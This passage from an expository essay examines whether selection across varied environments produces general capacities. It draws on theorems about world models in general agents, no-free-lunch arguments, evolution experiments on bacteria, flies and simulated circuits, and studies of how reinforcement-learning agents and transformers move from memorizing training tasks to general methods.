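Selection can also be varied within a single environment, by requiring survivors to achieve many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned to predict what its actions will do.

In their setup, the environment has a finite number of states and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. Goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching the depot and then the pottery, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate *r* is at most some fixed number for all goals of up to *n* steps, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − *r* times the best possible chance. If an action leads to a certain result with probability *P*, an observer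 can recover *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *r*))).

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a push opens a heavy door 80 percent of the time. The robot must commit at the start to opening the door either at most *k* times or more than *k* times in the next 100 pushes. A good robot picks the more likely goal, so its choice changes when *k* is near 80. By varying *k*, the observer finds the probability without watching the door. Robson's proof about unknown gambles works in a similar way, but the observer varies the odds to find out what the animal values.

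For the door, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Longest goals (steps) | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Lengthening the goals tightens the bound far more than making the robot more reliable does. An agent that is badly wrong about individual steps can't keep succeeding at long sequences even half as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that if every goal is about the very next state, even an optimal agent's choices put no useful limit on the probabilities, so a large number of immediate goals can't replace a few long ones.

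The agent also doesn't have to be good at every goal of a given length, because the proof uses only about *n* simple goals for each probability. Succeeding at some small sets of tasks therefore requires enough knowledge to plan for any other goal in the same environment. This is encouraging for the reply from breadth, because a few well-chosen tasks could provide enough variety. But the theorem shows only that an observer could extract a model from the agent's choices, not that the agent itself uses one to plan.

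Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

An agent learns less from pursuing many goals in one environment than from acting in many environments. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal perfectly in one environment without knowing the causal relations among features that occur together. For example, a robot can plan any route through a town if it knows that a pale, icy street will probably still be pale and icy a minute later. It needs to know whether one feature causes the other only when the two stop occurring together. Success at a thousand different errands in one town is therefore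 weak evidence that the robot will succeed in another.

### Starting from success

Both theorems of Richens and his colleagues show what an agent must have learned if it already succeeds across many changes or goals. They don't show that varied training produces such an agent, and the reply from breadth needs that too. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it will, and that it can't if its training data leave the causes undetermined.

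The theorem that robust agents must have causal models doesn't apply to the robot that subtracted separate amounts for hills and snow, because that robot was never robust. Someone who knew the theorem and had seen the robot's perfect training record could easily conclude, wrongly, that it understood braking. To use the theorem, we would have to know already that the robot does well in new conditions, which is what we wanted to predict.

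Several papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions while still starting from success. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces a limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret, which is closer to what selection scores. Suppose one of two bets wins 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. An agent that picks the worse bet 3 percent of the time wins 73.5 percent overall, which is 2 percent less than the best possible rate. Low regret thus limits how often an agent can be wrong about bets that aren't close. With one choice of constants, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

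1.73 ÷ √*n* + 1.5 × (average regret),

plus a smaller term. With an average regret of 0.02, this is about 0.085 for *n* = 1,000 and 0.035 for *n* = 100,000. The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, so an agent that is only good on average could keep some wrong beliefs indefinitely.

Nayebi also extends the argument to agents that can't see the full state of their environment, and shows that they must remember the distinctions that the tasks test. The agents can lack distinctions that no task tests. Nelson and Winter made a similar point about firms.

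Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows the agent to act at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two opposite goals always has at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

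Cifuentes explains that the extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. An optimal agent can mostly wander at random and needs its knowledge only for the first choice. The result might not hold if speed also mattered.

In most of the earlier theorems, the agent gets a label that identifies its task or the change in its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the label, so the agent has to work out its situation from experience, and any knowledge of the world must be in its memory. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) shows that an agent which succeeds at a limited set of aims must have a model of the actions relevant to those aims, but may not need to model anything else.

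### No free lunch

All these results assume that the new environment has something in common with the old ones. The "no free lunch" theorems show that some such assumption is unavoidable. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which every possible way of assigning answers to questions is equally likely. The answers in the training data are then no evidence about the other answers, so all learning methods do equally well on new questions, averaged over all possible assignments.

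Suppose there are ten street grades, and on each the robot should drive either fast or slowly. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible worlds, each with a different set of right speeds. After the robot has learned the right speed for eight of the grades, four worlds remain, one for each combination of answers on the other two. If these four are equally likely, any method will get one of the two grades right on average. A robot trained to slow down on steep streets will do no better on those two grades than one trained to speed up.

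This rules out a general capacity that works in every logically possible world. It also rules out any guarantee based on the amount of variety alone, because there are possible worlds in which everything a survivor learned is wrong about the next environment, however many it has been through.

But the theorem depends on treating all those worlds as equally likely. Suppose instead that the robot should drive fast below some grade and slowly above it. Only 11 worlds are then possible, and the robot can find the right one by trying four well-chosen grades. It then also knows what to do on the six grades it hasn't tried. If it tried only the four gentlest grades and found that driving fast was right on all of them, seven worlds would still be possible.

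Kolmogorov complexity is one way to express a preference for worlds like this. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pattern. "Fast up to grade 6, then slow" takes a short program, but nearly all possible patterns are arbitrary lists that take a program about as long as the list itself. Of all the ways to assign fast or slow to 1,000 situations, fewer than one in a million have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the full list of 1,000 bits. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore averages almost entirely over patterns with no structure to learn.

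*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to such problems. If so, the theorem may restrict learning little in practice. If every continuation were equally likely, nothing would follow about the next delivery even in a familiar town, and the as-if prediction would fail where everyone accepts it. So a skeptic who counts all the training towns as one environment can't use the theorem to reject predictions about the next town without also rejecting predictions about familiar ones.

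## What evolves when organisms face varied environments?

We can use learning theory to work out what a survivor must know to succeed in new conditions, but not whether selection in varied conditions will produce such a survivor. Biologists can test this by breeding bacteria, flies and other short-lived organisms in changing conditions for many generations and then moving them somewhere new. Sometimes the organisms evolve a general capacity, but often they evolve something simpler.

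### Five ways to live with two climates

Suppose an insect lives for one year, and each year is equally likely to be hot or cold. Selection could produce a generalist that does tolerably well in both, or two coexisting specialists, one for heat and one for cold. It could produce a switch, so that each insect develops into a hot or cold form depending on a cue such as spring temperature. It could produce bet-hedging, in which a parent has some offspring of each form whatever the cues, so that no single year is bad for all of them. Or it could produce learning, in which an insect adjusts its behavior during its life to what has worked so far.

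The ecologist Richard Levins, whose work Desmond builds on, analyzed this choice in his 1968 book *Evolution in Changing Environments*. He called an environment fine-grained if an individual meets both conditions many times in its life, and coarse-grained if the individual spends its life in one of them. In a fine-grained environment, the average score matters. A heat specialist that scores 1 in heat and 0.2 in cold averages 0.6. It therefore beats a generalist that scores 0.5 in both, but loses to one that scores 0.7. If hot and cold are different places and each insect stays in one, a heat specialist and a cold specialist can both beat the 0.5 generalist and coexist, provided that the insects in each place compete mainly with each other.

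When conditions change between generations, growth multiplies from year to year, so a high average number of offspring is no longer enough. The table gives the number of surviving offspring per parent for four types of insect. The switch responds correctly to its cue 90 percent of the time, and having it reduces surviving offspring by 0.1 per parent.

| Type | Hot year | Cold year | Long-run growth per year |
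|---|---|---|---|
| Heat specialist | 2 | 0.4 | × 0.89 |
| Generalist | 1.1 | 1.1 | × 1.1 |
| Bet-hedger, half of each form | 1.2 | 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Switch | 1.74 | 1.74 | × 1.74 |

The heat specialist averages 1.2 offspring, more than the generalist, but it dies out because one hot year and one cold year together multiply its numbers by 0.8. The switch beats bet-hedging only when the cue is right more than about 56 percent of the time.

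In real organisms, a trade-off between doing well in one place and doing tolerably in many may not be what usually limits generalists, according to the review *Evolution of Ecological Niche Breadth*. Coexisting types do evolve, though. In *The Dynamics of Diversification in Evolving Pseudomonas Populations*, Barrett and Bell (2006) found that populations of *Pseudomonas* bacteria stayed largely uniform in simple environments, and they credit complex environments with a major role in producing and maintaining diversity.

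Suppose one year is far hotter than any before it. The switch has only two forms, and the bet-hedger has the same two in a fixed mixture. The generalist and the specialists have one form each. Any of these might survive, but only the learner might be able to work out what to do, for instance by finding that shade helps. So even varied selection that has worked perfectly may produce only a well-chosen set of fixed responses.

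### When learning evolves

*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes a consensus among theorists that whether learning evolves depends largely on how predictable change is and on its time scale. A simple case shows why the amount of change is not enough to predict whether learning evolves. Suppose that a fly can lay its eggs on one of two fruits, only one of which is good for its young. A fly that learns chooses based on its own earlier experience, which is right with probability *r*. A fly with an inborn preference is right with probability *f*, the share of generations in which the fruit it prefers is the good one. If learning has no disadvantages of its own, selection favors it when *r* is greater than *f*.

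The learner does better when *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.6. The inborn preference does better when the world is steadier, with *f* at 0.95. It also does better when *f* stays at 0.6 but experience becomes so erratic that *r* drops to 0.55. Selection works against learning in this third world, even though it is the most variable of the three.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, bred fruit flies for 30 generations to test separately how the reliability of experience and changes in the best choice between generations affect the evolution of learning. Some patterns of change favored learning, and others selected against it. Selection favored learning most when experience was reliable and the best choice kept changing between generations.

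Learning also has a limited range. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* recounts that rats readily connect a stomach illness with something they tasted earlier, but not with a light or a sound. This makes sense in nature, where bad food usually has a taste. If only a light distinguished poisoned food from good food, the rats would probably fail to use that cue.

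### Bacteria and flies somewhere new

Most laboratory experiments have studied generalists instead of learners. Kassen's 2002 review of them found, roughly, that constant conditions produce specialists and changing conditions produce generalists. *Evolution of thermal performance curves* describes populations of *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled organism, that experienced random daily swings between high and low temperatures and ended up doing at least as well as populations that had specialized in either temperature. This is good evidence that adapting to a range of conditions need not reduce performance much in any one of them, but the test temperatures were familiar.

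In *Fluctuating temperature leads to evolution of thermal generalism*, Ketola, Mikonranta and colleagues (2013) let the bacterium *Serratia marcescens* evolve either at a constant 31°C or at temperatures that varied daily between 24 and 38°C, with the same mean. The bacteria from the varying regime grew better than those kept at 31°C across a range of temperatures, and also in the presence of viruses and predators that had played no part in their selection. Their advantage was less clear with stressful chemicals.

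A predator counts as new structure on the scale of novelty used for the delivery robot, because it introduces a new cause of death. The result therefore seems to support the reply from breadth, but faster growth could also explain it. Growing faster would help bacteria in many places without their responding to any of them, as very grippy tires would help a robot. The evolved bacteria were also less deadly to fruit flies, so their advantage didn't extend to every setting.

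A larger experiment was less encouraging. In *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018) grew eight species and one subspecies for 79 days, or about 86 generations. Ten populations of each lived at a constant 30°C, while another ten went through 20, 30 and 40°C in two-hour steps. The researchers then measured growth rate and yield, the amount of living matter a culture produces.

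| Test | Yield | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating, 20 and 40°C | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Constant 20°C | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Constant 30°C | 0.12 | −0.58 |
| Constant 40°C | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The numbers are standardized effects across all the species, and positive values favor the bacteria from the fluctuating regime. Only the higher yield in fluctuating temperatures and the slower growth at 30°C are statistically clear. Without one species with an unusually large gain, the effect on yield falls from 0.56 to 0.42 but remains clear.

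The bacteria improved under fluctuating temperatures but not detectably at a constant 20°C or 40°C, although they had experienced both temperatures several times a day. With only nine species, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage at 40°C. Still, the result fits Pigliucci's view that organisms adapt to a particular pattern of variation, not to variation in general.

The time scale may explain why the two experiments disagree. Both used *Serratia marcescens*, and neither of its two strains gained noticeably from the two-hour steps, even when tested in fluctuating temperatures. The experiments also used different temperature ranges, so time scale may not be the only cause. But *Adaptive evolution shapes the present-day distribution of the thermal sensitivity* explains that theory predicts generalists mainly when temperatures change across generations. If temperatures change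 strongly within one generation, an organism can do most of its growing during the hours that suit it.

The pattern of environmental variation also affects how fruit flies evolve. In *Data from temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists* (2013), flies from an environment that varied over time laid more eggs at every test temperature than flies from the other environments. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, variation in space did not produce generalists, and constant conditions did not produce specialists. In the more recent *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, predictable fluctuations improved flies' survival at high temperatures, while unpredictable ones changed how they reproduced.

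Competitors can also limit adaptation to varied environments. *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity* reports another recent experiment, in which viruses that infect bacteria evolved at temperatures alternating between 37 and 42°C. The fluctuations selected for generalists when a virus evolved alone, but a second virus constrained this adaptation. Laboratory experiments without competitors may therefore overestimate how well varied selection produces generalists in the wild.

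If we know which new condition is coming, exposing organisms to it directly may prepare them better than exposing them to varied conditions. In *Rapid evolutionary adaptation to elevated salt concentrations in pathogenic freshwater bacteria*, *Serratia marcescens* evolved for 133 days under different treatments, including fluctuating conditions. The bacteria that had lived in constantly high salt tolerated salt clearly better than those from the other treatments.

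### Doing well at once, or evolving to do well

A varied history can also help a population adapt after conditions change, even if it gives individuals no immediate advantage. In *Does Genetic Variation Maintained by Environmental Heterogeneity Facilitate Adaptation to Novel Selection?*, Huang, Tran and Agrawal (2016) separated these two effects. They kept 20 populations of fruit flies, each with 448 breeding adults, for about 110 generations. Five populations lived on food containing cadmium and five on salty food. Another five switched between the two foods every generation. In the last five, half the larvae grew up on each food before the adults mixed.

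The researchers then copied every population and kept the copies at 29°C instead of 25°C, exposing the larvae in each generation to a four-hour heat shock at 37°C. When they tested the original populations in the heat, the flies from varied diets had no advantage. On salty food they produced clearly fewer offspring than the salt specialists, and on cadmium they probably did worse than the cadmium specialists.

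But the populations with varied diets improved more over the next 16 to 22 generations of heat. The difference in female productivity was statistically clear when Huang and colleagues combined three tests (p = 0.01), though only the test on salty food showed it alone. They think the varied diets had preserved more genetic variation for selection to act on. Males' success in fathering offspring, however, improved clearly only in the populations that had lived on cadmium, and overall the varied diets made no difference to it.

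This supports the prediction about the population but not the one about the survivor. Some flies happened to carry useful genes already, and their descendants took over. Individual flies from the varied populations had not become better at handling heat.

Varied selection may also slow later evolution. Ketola and Kronholm (2023), in *Experimental evolution of evolutionary potential in fluctuating environments*, found that bacterial strains from fluctuating environments differed from each other more for non-genetic reasons. Selection can then act on less of the genetic variation, because an individual's success is less reliable as a predictor of what it will pass on.

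### Goals that change but share parts

Computer simulations can run for far more generations and let researchers control exactly what is new. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that evolution toward a changing goal can produce modular networks, made of nearly independent parts, if each new goal recombines the same subgoals. The changing goals seemed to lead the population to a region where good solutions for the different goals lay close together, so it could move between them quickly.

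Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether such populations also adapt faster to goals they have never met. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, each either 0 or 1, and one output. A circuit's score was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right output. One goal was

(*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*),

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. In two other goals, EQ, which gives 1 if the inputs match, replaced one XOR or the other. Some populations kept the first goal throughout. For others, the goal switched every 20 generations over a run of 100,000.

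A circuit that is perfect for the first goal gets only 8 of the 16 inputs right after one XOR in the goal is changed to EQ. Circuits that had evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to recover as those that had evolved under varying goals, which often needed only one generation and one or two mutations. The circuits from varying goals had separate modules for the two pairs of inputs, and their genes in effect stored information about past goals in a few "genetic triggers", places where a single mutation could switch a whole module from XOR to EQ.

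That explains their speed on old goals. To test them on new goals, Parter and colleagues started populations that were half one type and half the other, and watched which type's descendants took over.

| New goal | Share of runs won by circuits with a varied history | Grade of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Old parts in a new arrangement | About 75 percent | New combination |
| One part never met before, such as AND | About 70 percent | New structure within one part |
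| A function picked at random | About half | New structure throughout |

The varied circuits had evolved to suit goals in which the output depends on one fact about *x* and *y* and one fact about *w* and *z*. This helped with any goal of that form, even one containing an unfamiliar part, and was useless otherwise. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs have this form, so the circuits could generalize well beyond their three goals, but only within less than 1 percent of the possible goals.

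Parter and colleagues ran the same tests on simulated RNA, a chain molecule whose shape depends on its sequence. Molecules with a varied history won about 68 percent of the contests over new combinations of familiar shapes, but had no significant advantage when one part of the shape was new. The benefit for unfamiliar parts therefore depends on the system as well as the history.

Breadth was also easy to lose. Under an unchanging goal and slight pressure to use fewer gates, the circuits' readiness for new goals declined sharply within a few tens of generations. The circuits typically contained more gates than their current goal required, and selection removed the extra ones, just as it had shrunk the formula firms while the cost stayed at 40.

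*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* points out that populations in such simulations need genetic change to adapt each time the goal switches. A circuit that is perfect for one goal fails when the goal changes, and a mutated descendant succeeds. As with Huang's flies, the evidence is about how fast a population recovers, although here each circuit's design makes the useful mutation likely. The populations that evolved under changing goals had less genetic variation than those that evolved under a fixed goal.

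Varying the goal didn't produce modules in every simulation. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, which models hosts and parasites, modules did not evolve under any of the settings tested. It is also unclear how often varying goals produce modules in nature. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reported more modular metabolism in bacterial species from more variable habitats, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* could not confirm the link with more complete data on the bacteria's chemical reactions.

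### Learning eight patterns from three

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, treat evolution in varied environments as a learning problem, with past environments as the training examples and future ones as the test. They simulated a network of genes that influence each other while an organism develops. The body favoured by selection had four parts, such as antennae and front wings, and each part could take one of two forms. This gives 16 possible bodies, or eight if we count two bodies that differ in every part as one. Selection favoured only three of the eight, switching from one to the next. Kouvaris and colleagues then gave the evolved network thousands of random starting points and counted which bodies developed.

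The results depended heavily on how often the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the network produced a single body that combined the most common form of each part and so matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and three of the five other bodies, which selection had never used, though it produced the targets too often. The network did not produce all eight bodies at any switching speed.

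At a moderate speed, the match to all eight patterns improved at first and then deteriorated, while the match to the three familiar ones kept improving. In machine learning this is called overfitting, which means that a learner picks up accidental features of its examples along with the general pattern. Adding random noise to the targets delayed the deterioration. A penalty on strong connections between genes stopped it, but at least one pattern still never appeared.

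Only a penalty that favored fewer connections produced all eight. In three examples, any two body parts, such as the antennae and the tail, must either match in most cases or differ in most cases, because three is an odd number. Every pair of parts therefore looks related, even though the parts vary independently in the full set. Without the penalty, a network can encode these chance correlations. When each connection reduces fitness, the weak links that encode them disappear and the strong links within each body part remain.

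Better-chosen variety could also have removed the accidental links. Four of the eight patterns can be picked so that any two parts match in exactly two of them, which leaves no false link between any pair. The robot's towns lacked this independence of features because all the steep ones were dry.

The penalty worked because the body parts were independent. If a long tail had been useful only with large wings, a strong enough pressure to drop connections could have removed a link the organism needed. Kouvaris and colleagues found that too strong a penalty prevented the network from learning anything useful. Unlike Parter and colleagues, they tested only new combinations, so no organism had to develop a fifth body part or a third form of wing.

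### Did variety make people intelligent?

Humans live in nearly every climate and solve problems that none of their ancestors met, so they may seem the best evidence that broad selection produces behavior that works well in new situations. In the 1990s the paleoanthropologist Rick Potts proposed that "variability selection" shaped the human lineage. He argued that our ancestors lived through repeated and increasingly large swings between wet and dry conditions, and that lineages specialized for one habitat died out while those with flexible behavior, larger brains and varied diets survived.

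The evidence is mostly that periods of unstable climate coincide with changes in the fossil record. In 2021 Faith, Du and colleagues criticized this kind of pattern-matching in research on human origins, because the fossil record is incomplete and the climate records cover different places and time scales. Many other mammals lived through the same climate swings without evolving anything like human intelligence, so a varied climate can't have been enough to produce it.

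The time scale is also a problem for variability selection, because some major climate cycles last around 20,000 years, or about 800 human generations. An individual would hardly notice such a slow change, and a population could adapt to it by evolving from one specialist into another. Variability selection could have worked only if the swings were too abrupt or too frequent for that, or if the specialists had lost the genes they would need when the old conditions returned.

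The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed in 2004 that general intelligence evolved to solve problems that were new and did not recur, while specialized modules handled familiar ones. On this view, more intelligent people should do better with new kinds of problem but not with ancient ones.

Borsboom and Dolan objected in 2006 that Kanazawa had confused general intelligence, which as psychologists measure it describes differences between people, with an adaptation, which is a feature that members of a species share. Differences in height, for example, can't tell us why humans have legs. Evidence also counts against Kanazawa's prediction. In 2011 Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues found that people with higher general intelligence also reasoned better about social exchange and avoiding danger, which are among the oldest human problems.

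Even without these objections, a problem that never recurs can't select for anything on its own. A fire started by lightning may kill people who fail to think of a way out, but the survivors' descendants benefit only if they also meet problems that the same way of thinking can solve. Robalino and Robson's model meets this condition because what a player learns about other players' tastes stays relevant in new games. Kanazawa's account would similarly need a class of new problems that came up often enough to affect who survived and had enough in common for one capacity to handle them.

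## At what number of training tasks does memorizing give way to a general method?

Researchers can retrain a computer program on ten times as many tasks and keep everything else the same, whereas they can't rerun human evolution with ten times as many climates. They then test the program on held-out environments, meaning ones they didn't use in training. A program that has memorized what to do in each training task does well in training but badly on the test, while one that has learned a general method scores about the same on both.

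In these experiments, the switch from memorizing to a general method has taken between about a thousand and about a hundred thousand training tasks. The number depends on the kind of task, the size of the program and the length of training, so a number from one experiment doesn't carry over to another.

### Thousands of game levels

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without hitting obstacles. A computer builds each level from a random number, so the supply is practically endless. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another program on a new level every time. All had the same amount of practice. The program with unlimited levels played about 2 million, so a program with only 100 must have played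 each one roughly 20,000 times.

The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small neural network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

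When trained on 100 levels, both networks performed almost perfectly on those levels but failed a third of new ones. The gap between training and new levels shrank gradually as the number of training levels grew. It nearly disappeared at 4,000 levels for the deeper network and at about 16,000 for the smaller one.

Other games needed more training tasks. In one maze game, the program sees only the area around it and has to remember where it has been. After training on 16,000 mazes, the deeper network, with a memory added, solved 99 percent of those mazes but only 87 percent of new ones. The gap closed somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes.

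Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the gap in CoinRun without adding levels. Penalizing large weights in the network helped, and replacing some of the program's moves with random ones helped more, presumably because a memorized series of moves is not much use when random moves keep interrupting it.

CoinRun later became one of the 16 games in the Procgen suite. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained programs on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and found that it took as many as 10,000 to close the gap between scores on training levels and new ones. In many of the games, the training score also rose once the number of levels passed a certain point, whereas a program that was memorizing should find more levels harder to learn. The researchers attribute the rise to easier levels teaching skills that help with harder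 ones. If so, variety can make a general method easier to find as well as making memorizing harder.

They also ran a version in which the levels always came in the same order, and the program had to finish one to reach the next. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, it turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

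### Levels with other players in them

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) extended this work to four multiplayer games. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, with about ten runs for each number, and tested them on 100 other levels. In all four games, the gap in performance between training levels and new ones was close to zero at around 1,000 training levels.

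Variety sometimes made agents worse on familiar levels. In a capture-the-flag game, researchers rated teams on the Elo scale used in chess.

| Training levels | Rating on a level all teams had trained on | Rating on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

By the usual Elo formula, a team trained on 100 levels should win about two-thirds of its matches against a team trained on 10,000 levels when they play on the familiar level, and lose about two-thirds when they play on new ones. Selecting only for performance on the familiar level would therefore pick the team that does worse on new levels.

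In one game, six players pick apples, and an apple grows back only if there are others near it. The agents that did best had trained on a single level but were playing among agents that had trained on 10,000. Agents trained on 10,000 levels did worst when the others had trained on one. This may be because the broadly trained agents left enough apples for more to grow back, and the narrowly trained agents ate them. If agents like these competed for survival in the same orchard, broad training could be a disadvantage even though it makes the whole group better off.

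McKee and colleagues acknowledge that the number of levels is only a stand-in for variety. In all these experiments, the test levels were also new levels from the same generator as the training levels, which is the easiest kind of novelty.

### Two ideal solutions

A program's poor performance on new game levels is easier to detect than the method it is using. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a problem simple enough that they could calculate what a perfect memorizer and a perfect general method would each do.

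Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers. An example consists of eight random inputs and one output, which is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its matching hidden number, plus some noise. The network, a transformer like most language models, is given up to 16 examples from one task and has to predict each output from its inputs and the earlier examples. Its weights don't change while it does this, so it can learn about the task only from those examples, which is called in-context learning.

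During training, the hidden list always comes from a fixed set of *M* lists, but the inputs and noise are new each time. The test uses new lists drawn from the same source as the original *M*.

The perfect memorizer knows all *M* lists. It gives each one a weight of

exp(−(sum of squared errors so far) ÷ 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and then takes the weighted average of the lists. A list that fits the examples badly soon counts for almost nothing. The perfect general method is ridge regression, a standard statistical technique that fits a list directly to the examples and shrinks it slightly toward zero to allow for noise. It doesn't use the training lists at all.

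To see the difference, suppose each task has one hidden number, and the hidden numbers in training were 1 and 3. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. Ridge regression then estimates the hidden number by dividing the sum of input × output by 0.25 plus the sum of the squared inputs. If every input is 1 and the noise happens to be zero, the estimates are as follows.

| Hidden number | Memorizer, after one example | Ridge, after one example | Ridge, after four examples |
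|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a training task) | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.82 |
| −1 (a new task) | 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.94 |

The memorizer is better on the training task because it can identify the task from a single example. On the new task, its estimate settles at 1, the nearest value from its training tasks, and stays there however many more examples it gets.

### Where the network changes sides

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed almost exactly like the memorizer. With more, it began to do better than the memorizer on new tasks, and at 32,768 it did about as well as ridge regression.

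Raventós and colleagues then increased the practice on each task without adding tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, more practice made the network less like ridge regression. Beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more practice made it more like ridge regression. So more practice on the same tasks can suggest that a network will do better or worse on new ones, depending on whether the number of tasks is above or below the threshold.

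At 32,768 tasks, the network had seen each task about 3,900 times even with the least practice, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorize. It also wasn't just remembering the tasks imprecisely, because it did better than a memorizer built to do that. The researchers had this memorizer blur each list into a cloud of similar ones, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks.

This result is a problem for the as-if prediction. Training scored the network only on its *M* tasks, where the memorizer gets the best possible score. An observer who assumed that the network maximized its training score would therefore predict that it memorizes. Above the threshold, that prediction is wrong, and the network does well on new tasks because it scores below the maximum on its training tasks. To predict its behavior, the observer would also need to know which methods are easy for a network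 to learn.

The model needed far fewer training tasks than there were possible tasks. The threshold was roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 hidden numbers, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, so it doubled each time the count of hidden numbers doubled. With 32 numbers, there are over 4 billion possible patterns of positive and negative signs. A model that memorized would need training tasks close to nearly all of these patterns to do well on new tasks, but 66,000 tasks could include at most one in 65,000 of them.

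This number is also smaller than learning theory would suggest. By Baxter's theorem, ignoring constants, it is enough to have about as many tasks as the shared part of a network has weights. This transformer has about 1.6 million by a standard estimate. But the theorem covers any learner that does well in training, while the experiment tested only one kind of network.

### Bigger networks

A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Adding layers to it or widening them raised the threshold, though widening the larger network did not change its threshold. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate.

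In CoinRun, by contrast, the deeper network needed fewer levels. The two results may be compatible. The small CoinRun network solved only 90 percent of new levels even with an unlimited supply of training levels, so it seems to have had trouble learning a good general method, and a deeper network helped with that. In the regression problem, even the small transformer could learn something close to ridge regression, so extra size may have mostly provided more room for memorized tasks. If this is right, making a network bigger should reduce the number of tasks needed until the network can represent the general method well, and increase it after that.

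### Does the general method last?

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which describes how a general method can give way to memorizing as training goes on, also offers a formula for when this happens. It treats the network as weighing two considerations: how much better the memorizer predicts the training data, and how much more complicated it is. In simplified form, the logarithm of the odds that the network behaves like the memorizer is

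γ × *N*^(1−α) × (the memorizer's advantage in training) − (the penalty for its extra complexity),

where *N* is the number of training steps, and γ and α are constants. Early in training the penalty is larger, so the simpler general method comes first. The other term keeps growing with *N* and eventually overtakes it.

Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, the advantage is 0.1 and the penalty is 20. The odds are even after (20 ÷ 0.1)², or 40,000 steps. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the penalty, it takes 160,000 steps. More tasks also reduce the memorizer's advantage, because a long enough list of tasks contains something close to almost any task. If the advantage halves as well, it takes 640,000 steps. Doubling the number of tasks can therefore much more than double the time before the network starts to memorize.

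With three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted what transformers did on three quite different problems, including regression. Wider networks behaved as if the penalty for complexity were smaller, so they memorized more.

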